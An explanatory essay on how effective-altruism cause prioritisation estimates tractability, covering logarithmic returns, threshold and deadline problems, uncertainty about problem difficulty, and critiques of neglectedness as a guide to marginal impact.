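# Deadlines, thresholds and all-or-nothing payoffs in estimates of tractability

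## What "fraction solved per doubling" means

Cause prioritisation means comparing problems, such as malaria, factory farming or nuclear war, by how much good an extra dollar or year of work would do on each. Foundations and career advisers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, use it to decide where money and people should go. Their most common tool is the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework. Importance is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Neglectedness is how little the world already spends on it. Tractability is how much progress more spending would bring, usually measured as the expected fraction of the problem that doubling the resources would solve.

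The measure suits problems on which progress is gradual. Its meaning is less obvious for a mathematical proof, a treaty or a vaccine, whose value comes all at once or too late to matter.

### The three factors

The EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an encyclopaedia entry on the movement's main discussion site, credits the idea to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 for the grant-making project that became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford University, gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. The best-known statement of that form is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation. The factors are three ratios:

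- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", leaving good done per extra dollar. Suppose that eliminating a disease would save a million years of healthy life, that the world spends $10 million a year on it, and that doubling this sum would solve 10% of the problem. Each percentage point solved is worth 10,000 healthy years. Each 1% increase in resources costs $100,000 and solves a tenth of a point. The product is 0.01 healthy years per dollar, or $100 per healthy year.

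80,000 Hours once scored "solvability", its word for tractability, qualitatively. It later redefined solvability as the percentage of the problem that doubling the resources would be expected to solve. Its current rubric runs from 0.01% per doubling to 100%, a range of four orders of magnitude.

A reader commenting on Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) put tractability into one expression:

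tractability = u'(R) × R / u_total

Here R is the amount of resources now going to the problem, and u(r) is the difference in the world's utility between spending r on the problem and spending nothing. The slope of u at the present level of spending, u'(R), is the good that the next dollar does, and u_total is the value of u once the problem is solved. Multiplying u'(R) by R gives the good that doubling spending would do if every added dollar did as much good as the next one. Dividing by u_total gives that good as a fraction of the good from solving the whole problem. If importance is u_total and neglectedness is 1/R, the product of the three factors is exactly u'(R).

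The expression uses the slope at R, while "fraction solved per doubling" covers the whole stretch from R to 2R. For a smooth curve the difference is slight. But if a problem pays off only when spending reaches some level between R and 2R, the slope at R is zero and doubling the spending solves the whole problem. The expression then gives a tractability of 0%, while "fraction solved per doubling" gives 100%.

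The fraction solved also depends on the choice of u_total. 80,000 Hours defines solvability as a fraction of the *remaining* problem, but its rubric refers to the problem as defined under scale, and the two differ once much of the work has been done. One of Kwa's readers suspected that people habitually redefine problems so that they look mostly unsolved. Hardly anyone describes global undernourishment as more than 90% solved, although fewer than 10% of people are undernourished. Redefining a problem this way leaves good per dollar unchanged, because importance falls as tractability rises, but it makes tractability scores hard to compare across problems.

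### An identity and an assumption

The factorisation does not depend on how progress responds to spending. In a 2016 talk, "Prospecting for Gold", Cotton-Barratt called it "mathematically trivial" because he had added terms that cancel. He defended adding them because the pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. Fin Moorhouse, in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024), describes this bare version as "assumption-free". It holds whether progress follows a straight line, an S-shaped curve or a staircase, so it can't be used to predict what the next doubling will achieve.

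To get a prediction one has to add something, and what people usually add is that importance and tractability stay the same as resources grow. Call the constant tractability T. Rearranging the expression above gives u'(R) = T × u_total / R, and the only curves with that slope are logarithmic:

u(R) = T × u_total × ln R + a constant

Every doubling then adds the same amount, T × u_total × ln 2. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, a problem that is 10% solved per doubling has a T of about 0.14. In the disease example, the first extra 100,000 healthy years cost $10 million, the next 100,000 cost $20 million and the next $40 million. The assumption can hold only over a limited range of R, because a logarithm falls without limit as R approaches zero and rises without limit as R grows, while the fraction of a problem solved must stay between 0 and 100%.

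The assumption has some support inside that range. 80,000 Hours holds that returns "most likely diminish logarithmically". Cotton-Barratt went further in an essay on research fields, proposing a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas that contain many disparate problems. Under this law, a field's output should grow linearly when its budget grows exponentially. He pointed to new drug approvals in the United States, which had risen roughly linearly while research spending grew exponentially. He compared the law to Moore's law, as a first approximation, and expected it to fail at both ends of a field's life, with higher returns early and lower returns late.

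That evidence concerns whole fields, in which many small successes add up. For a single problem, the case rests on ignorance. Cotton-Barratt argued that if nobody knows even roughly how much effort a problem will take, each doubling of effort has about the same chance of being the one that solves it. In a comment on Kwa's post, he called the logarithmic model "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting belief that people may abandon if they understand the structure of a problem.

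### Kwa's hundredfold range

If tractability is roughly constant within each problem, how much does it vary between problems? Kwa's post begins with an imagined exchange in which Amy says that cause A is 300 times larger in scale than cause B. Bernard answers that A might also be 100 times less tractable, so B still deserves a good share of the resources. Kwa thinks Bernard's claim is far stronger than he realises.

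Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable gains 1% per doubling, so it needs ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present resources, to reach an expected 10%. Kwa thinks that few problems are this hard if they are solvable at all. He argues that with a thousand times the resources, humanity would have much more than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture about prime numbers. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be about 100% solved by a single doubling, but such problems are rare among those that are also large and neglected. Most candidates therefore lie between 1% and 100% per doubling, which is a hundredfold range, while the 80,000 Hours rubric covers a ten-thousandfold range.

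The top of the range is close to arithmetic, since no doubling of resources can solve more than the whole of a problem. The bottom is a judgement about what a thousandfold increase would achieve, so it concerns the average of ten doublings. It applies to the next doubling, the one a donor funds, only if returns are assumed to be logarithmic. A thousandfold increase could be almost certain to solve a problem even if a twofold increase would achieve nothing. One commenter asked whether the argument assumed its conclusion. The reply was that it assumes tractability changes little with neglectedness and derives the narrow range from that. This seems logically right, but the conclusion is only as secure as that assumption.

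The range also depends partly on which problems are counted. Another commenter tried to find a counterexample by estimating how many hours a high-school student would need for various mathematical tasks: about 10 for a huge multiplication by hand, about 100 for a median olympiad question, some 3,000 for an ordinary research question and 100,000 or more for a question far ahead of its time. These estimates span four orders of magnitude, but only two if the very easy and very hard tasks are left out, and the commenter came to agree with Kwa. A third reader doubted that the range extends to fields with almost no spending, having studied adaptation to extreme heat as a possible area for donors and found no organisations to fund.

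Kwa lists three kinds of exception. Some problems, such as teleportation, may be impossible in principle. Others have no plan of attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel or antigravity because "we do not have an attack". And some problems have returns so far from logarithmic that the next doubling achieves unusually little.

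He also treats problems with linear returns separately. His example is a pile of rubbish in the back yard, where each load costs about the same to haul away. If clearing the whole pile costs $1,000, increasing spending from $10 to $20 removes 1% of it, while increasing spending from $500 to $1,000 removes half. Tractability per doubling rises fiftyfold, even though each dollar removes the same amount of rubbish. For such problems, Kwa recommends estimating the percentage solved per dollar instead of per doubling. According to the EA Forum entry, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder made a related change by replacing neglectedness with "leverage", a factor that also fits constant and increasing returns.

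### Work done and value gained

"% of the problem solved" can mean either the share of the necessary work that is complete or the share of the attainable value that the world has received. For cash transfers to people in extreme poverty, Moorhouse's example of a gradual problem, the two shares match because each 1% of progress adds about the same value, even if the programme then stops.

The fraction of work done and the fraction of value gained can differ greatly, as in a proof that takes 100 steps. After 99 steps the work is 99% complete, but its value is close to nothing if nobody ever finds the last step. If "fraction solved" means work, the problem is tractable throughout, but each step has zero importance until the hundredth. If it means value, each percentage point has the same importance, but tractability is zero until the last step. Either definition gives the right product of importance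 and tractability if it is used for both. An analyst who combined the value of the full solution with the rate of progress in work would wrongly credit each of the first 99 steps with 1% of the theorem's value.

The ambiguity remains when the number of steps is uncertain. Moorhouse points out that under the work measure, the importance of the next bit of effort is then very likely zero, with a small chance of being the entire value of the solution. Under the value measure, the same gamble is part of tractability instead. One can also redefine the problem as raising the *chance* of a solution by a given number of percentage points. Moorhouse allows that the tractability of this new problem could be constant, but warns that this is an estimate of the difference extra resources would make, which is separate from how hard the original problem is.

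80,000 Hours in effect uses this redefinition. It scores a 10% chance of solving all of a problem the same as a certain 10% reduction, so that an attempt to invent a malaria vaccine can be compared with a programme that hands out bed nets. "Fraction solved" then means the expected share of the value, which for an all-or-nothing problem is the change in the probability of solving it. This is the most defensible reading because it keeps the product of the factors meaningful for every kind of problem. It also means that rapid progress through the visible work is evidence of high tractability only if it makes finishing more likely.

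### Thresholds, deadlines and discrete wins

Problems can depart from the smooth model in several ways, which are easy to confuse because in each of them effort seems wasted until it suddenly pays off. A threshold is a minimum amount of resources below which nothing is achieved. For someone saving for a $400 plane ticket, doubling their savings from $200 to $400 makes the journey possible, but doubling them from $100 to $200 doesn't get them any part of it. The curve u(R) still exists, but it is a step, so the value of a doubling depends entirely on where it starts.

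When there is a deadline, the value of work depends on when it is done as well as how much is done. Suppose a job application takes eight hours and closes on Friday. An applicant who has put in four hours by Thursday can double the total by working late that night or by working through the weekend, but the weekend work is worth nothing because it comes too late. A curve that depends only on R cannot represent this difference. For this reason, threshold models often have an implicit deadline. In reply to a comment, Moorhouse explained that his all-or-nothing model does not include time, and that "solving" in it means solving by some date or before some other event.

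Results can arrive as discrete wins even when the expected gain from a doubling is a small fraction of the problem. Suppose that residents want pedestrian crossings at four equally dangerous junctions, and the council votes on each. Each crossing would solve a quarter of the problem, half a crossing would solve none of it, and no fixed number of letters or meetings secures a vote. If doubling the campaign would add a 40% chance of winning one more crossing, the expected gain is 10% of the problem. This matches Kwa's baseline figure, although the extra campaigning will either win another crossing, and so solve a quarter of the problem, or win nothing.

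## How uncertainty about a threshold turns a step into a slope

The expected return on the crossings campaign was fairly smooth because nobody knew which letter or meeting would win a vote. When a problem has a single threshold, uncertainty about where it lies can also smooth the expected return. Cotton-Barratt describes such a problem by its difficulty, D. Total resources below D achieve nothing, and resources of D or more solve the problem. He has in mind one-off problems without close precedents, such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling the Goldbach conjecture, an open question about prime numbers. Giving a laptop to every child falls outside the model because it repeats a known task and its cost is easy to estimate.

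### The chance of crossing the threshold

Suppose the world has spent z on the problem and a donor adds a small amount δ. The addition makes the difference only if D lies between z and z + δ. Let F(z) be the probability that D is no greater than z, and let f(z), the probability density of D, be the slope of F at z. Then

chance that the addition is decisive = F(z + δ) − F(z) ≈ f(z) × δ

For each possible value of D, the donor's money still solves either the whole problem or none of it. The slope comes only from averaging over these values. "Fraction solved per doubling" is then the probability that D lies between z and 2z.

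How large that probability is depends on what one believes about D. Cotton-Barratt's working assumption is a log-uniform distribution between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y, which gives

chance of success by the time spending reaches z = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

The slope of this curve is f(z) = 1 / (z × ln(y/x)). Multiplying it by z gives the constant 1 / ln(y/x), which is the T of the logarithmic formula in the previous section. Assuming logarithmic returns on a single problem is therefore the same as assuming log-uniform beliefs about its difficulty.

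In Kwa's baseline problem, difficulty is log-uniform between $10 million and $10 billion. That range is a factor of 1,000, or 9.97 doublings, so each doubling of spending adds 10.0 percentage points to the chance of success. At $100 million, another $1 million adds about 0.14 points; at $1 billion, it adds a tenth of that.

The log-uniform curve, which is flat on a logarithmic scale, expresses the ignorance that Cotton-Barratt appealed to in defending logarithmic returns. As a rough test, he suggests that no tenfold range should hold more than 30% of the probability. The example narrowly fails because each of its three tenfold ranges holds a third, though he treats the 30% figure as adjustable. He also concedes that the flat curve is never exactly right, but in the case he draws, it stays within about a factor of two of a more realistic curve over the central range.

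The assumption of logarithmic returns is less accurate when people know something definite about one end of the range. Suppose a slow, repetitive method would certainly work with 100,000 units of resources, but a quicker one might exist. The probability distribution for D, the amount required, then has a spike at 100,000. Returns may be roughly logarithmic well below the spike but not near it. The assumption is also less accurate at the low end if a large part of the work is predictable, because D can't be less than that part requires.

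### What failure teaches

The figure of 10.0 points is a forecast made before any work begins. If the world has spent z and would have noticed success, D must be greater than z. One then discards the part of the distribution below z and scales up the rest. The chance of success from the next unit becomes

f(z) / (1 − F(z)) = 1 / (z × ln(y/z))

After $100 million without success in the example, a hundredfold range remains, or 6.64 doublings, so the next doubling now adds 15.1 percentage points to the chance of success. The figure has risen because failure has ruled out a third of the places where the threshold could have been, while the ceiling has stayed at $10 billion. This leads to an absurd result near the ceiling. After $5 billion without success, the model implies that the next doubling is certain to work.

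A Pareto distribution, which follows a power law and has no ceiling, avoids the absurdity. Cotton-Barratt arrives at it by assuming that people know nothing about the scale of the problem. He credits Fallenstein and Mennen with proposing it for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. After z units of resources have been spent without success, the chance of success from another unit is α/z, where α is a constant that sets how thick the tail is. The next doubling of resources then succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−α), however much the world has already spent. An α of about 0.235 gives 15.1% for each doubling. Choosing α is difficult. Cotton-Barratt hoped to estimate it from a broad class of solved problems, and he thought people would find it easier to name a plausible ceiling.

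Both distributions assume that a solution exists. When the essay appeared for discussion as the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a reader asked how long Cotton-Barratt would expect to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it worked. Cotton-Barratt replied that the model's probabilities are conditional on the task being possible. One therefore multiplies the value of the work by p, the probability that the task is possible.

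The value of p must be the current one, because failure lowers it. Suppose the example problem initially had a 50% chance of being impossible. If it were solvable, there would be a one-third chance of solving it by the time spending reached $100 million. If it is still unsolved at that point, the remaining possibilities are "impossible", with weight 1/2, and "solvable but not yet solved", with weight 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that the problem is solvable has therefore fallen to 40%, and the next doubling adds 0.40 × 15.1 = 6.0 points. The following table gives the results at other levels of spending.

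| Spent without success | Next doubling, if surely solvable | Chance it is solvable, from a 50% prior | Next doubling, with that prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10.0% | 50% | 5.0% |
| $100 million | 15.1% | 40% | 6.0% |
| $1 billion | 30.1% | 25% | 7.5% |
| $5 billion | 100% | 9% | 9.1% |

The last column is much flatter than the second because two effects nearly cancel. Each failure makes the problem look less likely to be solvable, but it also narrows the range in which any solution must lie. This near-cancellation depends on trusting the ceiling. With a Pareto distribution, which has no ceiling, and the same doubt about solvability, the value of the next doubling would fall steadily.

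Real researchers usually know more than that they have failed so far. Nobody thinks that an extra $100 will finish fusion today. Cotton-Barratt therefore writes tractability as a product:

tractability = p × θ / ln(y/z)

Here p is the chance of success before spending reaches y, and θ corrects for how far the present position departs from the log-uniform model. Sending people to other stars would have a θ near zero, because it cannot succeed early. The logarithm has a limited effect. If the ceiling y is ten times present spending z, 1/ln(y/z) is 0.43, and if it is a million times present spending, it is 0.07. A hundred-thousandfold disagreement about the ceiling thus changes tractability only sixfold. This gives some support to Kwa's narrow range, but only for problems that are probably solvable and might be solved soon.

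The same essay applies the formula to fusion. An extra dollar is unlikely to decide whether the world gets fusion, so Cotton-Barratt values it by how much sooner fusion arrives. If annual spending is $5 billion, a dollar brings fusion forward by one five-billionth of a year. He supposes that fusion would be worth $1,000 billion a year and has a 50% chance of arriving by the time spending has grown a hundredfold. The return is then (1,000/5) × 0.5/4.6, or about $22 per dollar. He offers this as a first guess that might justify a more careful calculation. The estimate also assumes that a late solution is still worth having, which is not true when there is a deadline.

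### When the approach may be at fault

In the threshold model, all effort counts toward one total, so failure can only mean that D is larger than hoped. But people also fail because they are trying the wrong thing. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, builds a model with both explanations. A solver uses resources to think up each new approach. Some approaches are valid and the rest can never work. The problem is either easy or hard, and a valid approach leads to a breakthrough faster when the problem is easy. The solver sees only whether a breakthrough has come.

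If v is the chance that an approach is valid and λ is the rate at which a valid approach yields breakthroughs, the chance that K units of effort on one approach bring no success is

S(K) = 1 − v + v × e^(−λK)

One of Wu's illustrations sets v at 75%, gives even odds that the problem is hard, and sets λ at 2 for an easy problem and 1 for a hard one. With these values, the formula implies that one unit of fruitless effort lowers the probability that the first approach is valid from 75% to 43% and raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 60%. A second unit, which doubles the total effort, has a 30% chance of success if spent on the same approach and a 54% chance if spent on a new one. The "fraction solved per doubling" therefore depends on how the extra effort is used.

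Suppose the second unit goes to a new approach and fails too. The belief that the problem is hard rises again, to 69%. The belief that the first approach is valid also rises, from 43% to 45%, because the problem's difficulty is now a more likely explanation for its failure. This is why Wu's solver goes back to old ideas. If the difficulty were known, the best policy would be to give each approach a fixed amount of effort and then drop it for good. When the difficulty is unknown, the solver works on the newest approach until it has had as much effort as the others, then often divides effort among all of them before looking for another. In the illustration, the solver switches to a second approach after 1.06 units of effort, starts working on both after 2.12, and looks for a third after 2.25.

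Wu also finds that the best response to failure depends on whether a hard problem is merely slow to solve or impossible. If it is merely slow, long failure on the existing approaches eventually suggests that they were all flawed. Effort on a flawed approach provides no evidence about difficulty, so the solver's estimate of difficulty moves back towards its starting value. The solver then becomes willing to try something new, and never gives up for good. If "hard" means impossible, each exhausted approach makes it more likely that the problem can't be solved at all. With the illustration's 75% and even odds, the chance of impossibility would rise to 80% after one exhausted approach and to 94% after two. Wu's solver therefore stops looking for new approaches after a finite number.

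Wu doesn't fit the model to any record of research, but it does show how much of the logarithmic pattern comes from ignorance about difficulty. In a continuous version where difficulty is known, the best search opens new approaches at a steady pace, so every unit of effort has the same chance of success. If that chance is 1%, going from 10 units to 20 succeeds about 10% of the time, while going from 100 to 200 succeeds about 63%. The chance per unit falls off like 1/z only if beliefs about difficulty are spread over a wide range.

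### Why a best guess misleads

Moorhouse's post on point estimates uses the threshold model to warn against a familiar argument: the world is not on track to solve some problem, a concentrated push would probably be enough, so almost all the value of a solution is at stake in the push. He thinks that work on AI alignment is prone to this reasoning. The mistake is to treat a best guess about D as its true value.

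Suppose the rest of the world will spend $100 million and a group of donors can add another $100 million. If the donors take the threshold D to be $150 million, their money looks certain to be decisive. If D is instead log-uniform between $15 million and $1.5 billion, a range centred on the same figure, the chance that their money is decisive is 15.1%. If the range runs from $1.5 million to $15 billion, the chance is 7.5%. On a logarithmic scale, the chance is the distance from $100 million to $200 million divided by the width of the whole range, so doubling the width halves the chance. Moorhouse recommends "moderate fatalism", in which people expect that they probably won't make the difference but find the small chance worth the effort.

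Cotton-Barratt replied that the error can also make a donation look less useful than it is. If the donors' best guess for D is $300 million, their $100 million looks useless, because it will bring total spending to only $200 million. Once they allow that D might be anywhere from $30 million to $3 billion, the chance that their money makes the difference is again 15.1%.

Moorhouse's result assumes that the relevant stretch of spending already lies inside the range of plausible difficulties, so a wider range can only spread the probability more thinly. If the best guess is far from present spending, a wider range at first raises the chance that a small addition is decisive, because it gives some weight to thresholds within reach. For a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, this continues until the standard deviation equals the distance between present spending and the centre, after which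 more width lowers the chance. Wide uncertainty therefore moves the estimated chance away from both 0 and 1, which helps the case for funding if the point estimate put the threshold out of reach and hurts it if the point estimate put the threshold within reach.

### Many thresholds in one field

For a single problem, the slope exists only in people's expectations. Afterwards, the record of success against spending will show a step. Cotton-Barratt's "law of logarithmic returns" is the stronger claim that the actual output of a whole field will look roughly logarithmic.

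For example, a field might have ten problems that cost about $1 million each, ten that cost about $10 million and ten that cost about $100 million. Solving the first batch would cost about $10 million, the second $100 million and the third $1 billion. If harder problems are no more valuable on average than easier ones, each batch yields roughly the same benefit, and so does each tenfold increase in spending. Cotton-Barratt adds the condition that no single discovery is far more valuable than the others. If one is, the field's returns jump when it is made, and the model for a single problem may fit better.

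He also asks whether the pattern survives poor choices about what to work on. Researchers who knew everything would start with the problems that offered the most benefit for the effort, while researchers who knew nothing might work on all of them at once. He models the second case in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. As total effort rises from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of an extra unit falls by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. With 200 problems, which span a wider range of difficulty, the factor is 1.9. He suspects the gap from logarithmic returns arises because the model runs out of problems, whereas real fields tend to find new ones.

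The historical evidence mostly resembles the drug approvals, with output rising in a straight line while resources grow exponentially. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported this pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt derived the law from theory before he came across Rescher's work, so the match is slightly stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. He also cites experience curves, the tendency of production costs to fall by a fixed percentage each time output doubles.

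The evidence from the sciences is more mixed. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the principle on publication data for nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. It held for both disciplines except in their early phases, when a square-root law seemed to fit better. Under a square-root law, each doubling adds 41% more than the one before, so young fields would become more tractable per doubling as they grew. Even in the mature phases, the relation between manpower and the number of first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly. For new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics, returns were constant or increasing.

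The choice of measure matters in agriculture too. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) summarises data on crop research collected by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. Research effort grew 6- to 24-fold, depending on the measure, while soybean yields kept growing at about 1% a year and growth in corn yields apparently slowed from around 3%. This is strong evidence of diminishing returns, but steady percentage growth is exponential, and logarithmic returns in bushels would produce a straight line. Returns are logarithmic only if progress is measured in percentage improvements. Cotton-Barratt does the same for experience curves by assuming that breakthroughs multiply one another's effects. A few decades of data could hardly distinguish exponential from linear growth anyway, because 40 years of 1% growth multiplies a yield by 1.49, and a straight line with the same initial growth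 multiplies it by 1.40.

A logarithmic fit also doesn't show that spending caused the progress. Almost anything that rises steadily while its budget grows exponentially will fit a logarithmic curve, including progress that owes much to other fields or to the passage of time. Cotton-Barratt says it is unclear whether the drug figures are entirely due to researchers having picked the easiest discoveries first. To illustrate the law, he supposes that medical research grows by 3% a year and adds six months of healthy life per decade. Doubling total research would then add about 14 months, but only if research caused the whole gain.

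These data are strong evidence of diminishing returns in mature fields. They are weaker evidence that the returns are logarithmic, because several other curves also have roughly the right shape. They provide little evidence about a single threshold problem, where the case for smooth returns still depends on how widely one's beliefs about D are spread.

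## When the threshold is known or early work achieves nothing

This example shows roughly how much uncertainty smooth returns require. Suppose the median difficulty is three doublings above the resources spent so far, so an even chance of success requires eight times those resources. Suppose also that beliefs about the difficulty, D, follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of σ doublings. About two-thirds of the probability lies within σ doublings of the median, which is a factor of 1.4 either way if σ is 0.5 and a factor of 8 if σ is 3.

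If the problem is still unsolved today, the chance that it falls to doubling number k is

[Φ((k − 3)/σ) − Φ((k − 4)/σ)] / [1 − Φ(−3/σ)]

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The division removes the levels of difficulty that present spending has already ruled out.

| σ, in doublings | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Returns per dollar rise until total spending reaches |
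|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 47.7% | 7.1 times the present level |
| 1 | 2.1% | 13.6% | 34.2% | 4.9 times |
| 2 | 9.8% | 16.1% | 20.5% | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 11.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% | already falling |

If σ is half a doubling, the third doubling is about 15,000 times as likely to succeed as the first, so no single tractability figure could describe the problem. That ratio falls to 1.4 if σ is three doublings, and using a single figure would then do little harm.

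The last column differs from the others because each doubling costs twice as much as the one before. In the bottom row the third doubling adds more than the first but costs four times as much, so each dollar achieves less. If the median is d doublings away, returns per dollar diminish from the start whenever σ² is greater than d/ln 2, which in this example means σ has to exceed 2.1 doublings.

In the replies to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Kwa gave a rough test for treating beliefs as log-uniform. In the thick part of the distribution, the probability should not change by more than about 1.5 times from one doubling to the next. Passing that test here takes a σ of about 2.2 doublings, or uncertainty about the difficulty by a factor of 4.6 either way. That much uncertainty seems modest for an unsolved scientific problem but large for a building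 project. The test is more lenient when the threshold is far off, because small changes between doublings compound. With a median ten doublings away and a σ of 4.7, beliefs would just pass, yet the first doubling would add a 1.1% chance of success and the tenth 8.6%.

### What makes a threshold knowable

People can sometimes put a firm lower limit on D without knowing how to solve the problem. One reason is fixed costs, which someone must incur before producing anything. Moorhouse's *Concave and convex altruism* (2022) gives the example of a photographer who has to travel to an office and set up the equipment before taking a single picture. After that, extra pictures take little effort. He calls the stretch before the first picture a "valley of zero marginal impact". Returns need not increase beyond the valley. If every later picture costs the same, the average cost still falls, because the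 cost of the visit is spread over more pictures.

Small organisations have fixed costs too. In 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities*, Ben Todd objects to the common belief that a charity's fifth employee obviously adds less than its fourth. Legal registration takes a large organisation about as long as a small one, and a larger staff can specialise. Sempere (2026), in *Grow vs stay small for startup nonprofits*, presumes the opposite, that new charities are by default more cost-effective while they are small, but still thinks growth is worthwhile because the total impact is larger. The two views are compatible if returns rise over the first few hires and fall later, but they lead to opposite advice about a charity whose position on that curve is unknown.

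Minimum scale is a stronger reason, because it can put the threshold far above present spending. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a COVID vaccine, in the same comment in which he called logarithmic returns an ignorance prior. When the disease emerged, nobody had spent anything on making and distributing a vaccine. Going from $1 million to $2 million would not have given an appreciable chance of success, because $2 million could not pay for delivery to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have. Spread over five billion people, $2 million is 0.04 cents each and $200 billion is $40 each. Someone who ignored this and spread their beliefs about the threshold log-uniformly from $1 million to $200 billion would give the doubling from $1 million to $2 million a 5.7% chance of success.

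The vaccine example also has a predictable remainder, which is work of known cost that follows the uncertain part. Suppose that the research for some product will cost between $1 million and $1 billion, with equal probability for each doubling, and that manufacturing will then cost $1 billion. The research cost is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, or nearly ten doublings, but the total must lie between $1.001 billion and $2 billion, a range of about one doubling. Raising total spending from $1 billion to $2 billion is certain to succeed, and no earlier doubling achieves anything.

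However, the tractability of research spending depends on who pays for the factory. If a government has promised to fund manufacturing as soon as the research succeeds, a research donor can leave the $1 billion out of the threshold. Research spending then has ordinary tractability, with each doubling adding about 10 percentage points to the chance of a product. The same spending would have zero tractability if the donor had to fund the factory too.

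### The case against favouring neglected problems

Under logarithmic returns, a dollar does more good where less has already been spent, other things being equal. If early work achieves nothing, the opposite can be true. In *A cause can be too neglected*, the EA Forum author saulius (2020) came to this view after looking into baitfish, fish stocking and the rodents that people feed to pet snakes. Almost nobody worked on these issues, which at first seemed an advantage. But a newcomer would have to build up knowledge from scratch, found an organisation staffed by beginners, and persuade supporters to care about something they had never heard of. A donor who wanted to fund suicide hotlines, by contrast, could give to existing organisations.

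One reader doubted that the set-up costs were so high, since animal advocates already knew how to run campaigns against companies. saulius replied that such campaigns need companies with a public face and customers who care about animals, and that the baitfish trade has neither. Experience with lobbying legislators might transfer better. The post calls set-up costs only a minor argument against new causes, because people also learn how promising a cause is by trying it.

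In a podcast interview that saulius quotes, MacAskill gave war between great powers as a larger example. He said people agree that it matters but can't say what they would do about it. He took this as evidence that returns follow an S-shaped curve, with an early period in which people are still working out where they can contribute. He also said that AI risk and biological risk were too small and specialised as causes to absorb many people. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, argues more generally that returns curves differ in both scale and shape, so the value of the next dollar can't be read directly from the amount already spent. He expects the first $10,000 in most causes to be spent on setting priorities, organising, and projects that later turn out to be poor choices.

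*Against neglectedness* includes a broader criticism of 80,000 Hours' factors. It separates gradual or "distributed" problems from all-or-nothing or "clustered" ones, such as eliminating an infectious disease or inventing a vaccine. The essay argues that if a clustered problem needs a fixed amount of work, someone will have to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, so every hour is worth the same and diminishing returns are largely irrelevant. It proposes measuring scale by the *average* value of a percentage point.

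This is a sensible way to value the whole project, or one hour of a project that will certainly be finished. If the project may stop at 90% complete, valuing it this way repeats the mistake of crediting each early step of an unfinished proof with 1% of the theorem's value.

The same essay points out that the formula fails for an untouched problem, since any spending is an infinite percentage increase on zero. When the same objection came up under his own post, saulius said he found the model more confusing than helpful for new causes. One can avoid the difficulty by asking what a specific sum, such as the first $5 million, would achieve.

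A reply to *Against neglectedness* offers a formula for fields that can't absorb money:

effective resources = funding^0.5 × talent^0.5

In a field with no skilled people, funding of any size achieves nothing. The extreme-heat field, which has no organisations to fund, is roughly in this position. Doubling both money and workers doubles effective resources, while doubling money alone raises them by 41%. If funding quadruples and the number of workers stays the same, an extra worker contributes twice as much as before. A field can therefore be short of staff even when extra donations would add little. The exponents of 0.5 are only a suggestion, but the formula shows why a heavily funded problem might still be a good choice of career.

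Political movements are the most familiar case of critical mass. In the discussion of *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, the post's author says that if each recruit brings in one more person, a movement's influence is multiplied but the next recruit costs the same. Returns increase only if that cost falls as the movement grows, because its name becomes known or social norms shift. A commenter had claimed that studies of lobbying and campaign finance suggest diminishing returns. The author replied that the lobbying evidence compared issues, and found lobbying more effective on those with little public attention. That does not show whether a second dollar spent on the same issue does less than the first.

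The same author gives an economic reason to expect charities to be on the rising part of the curve more often than companies. A company with increasing returns can expand, undercut its rivals and take their customers, so competition tends to push companies to a size where returns have stopped increasing. A charity can do this only if donors notice that its costs have fallen and move their money. Donors might notice this at a well-studied malaria charity, but probably not in climate research.

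Technologies that become cheaper with use are another example. Donny Feng argues that solar power is on the steep part of an S-shaped curve, even though renewable energy attracted $386 billion of investment in the first half of 2025, most of it for solar. More deployment lowers costs and encourages other people to build storage and grid connections. Cotton-Barratt cited the same kind of cost decline in support of logarithmic returns, and both can be right. If costs fall by 20% with each doubling of output, the percentage saving per doubling is constant, while the number of panels a dollar buys rises by 25%. Even if returns are increasing, a dollar spent on solar could do less good than a dollar spent elsewhere, as Moorhouse warns in a footnote to *Concave and convex altruism*.

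### Whether early money and averaging restore smooth returns

One reply to these critics is that early work can attract later money. A pilot project that achieves nothing directly may persuade a large funder to pay for the rest, so its value includes the higher chance that the work is completed. Feng criticizes neglectedness as a universal measure but accepts that a donor who enters an empty field may draw in others, while a donor to a crowded one probably won't. Cotton-Barratt thinks this effect can restore something like logarithmic returns in expectation. He denies that it did so for the first $2 million of vaccine spending, because far larger sums were obviously coming whatever the early work did. The reply therefore applies to causes whose future funding is in doubt, and it depends on how much the early money changes that funding.

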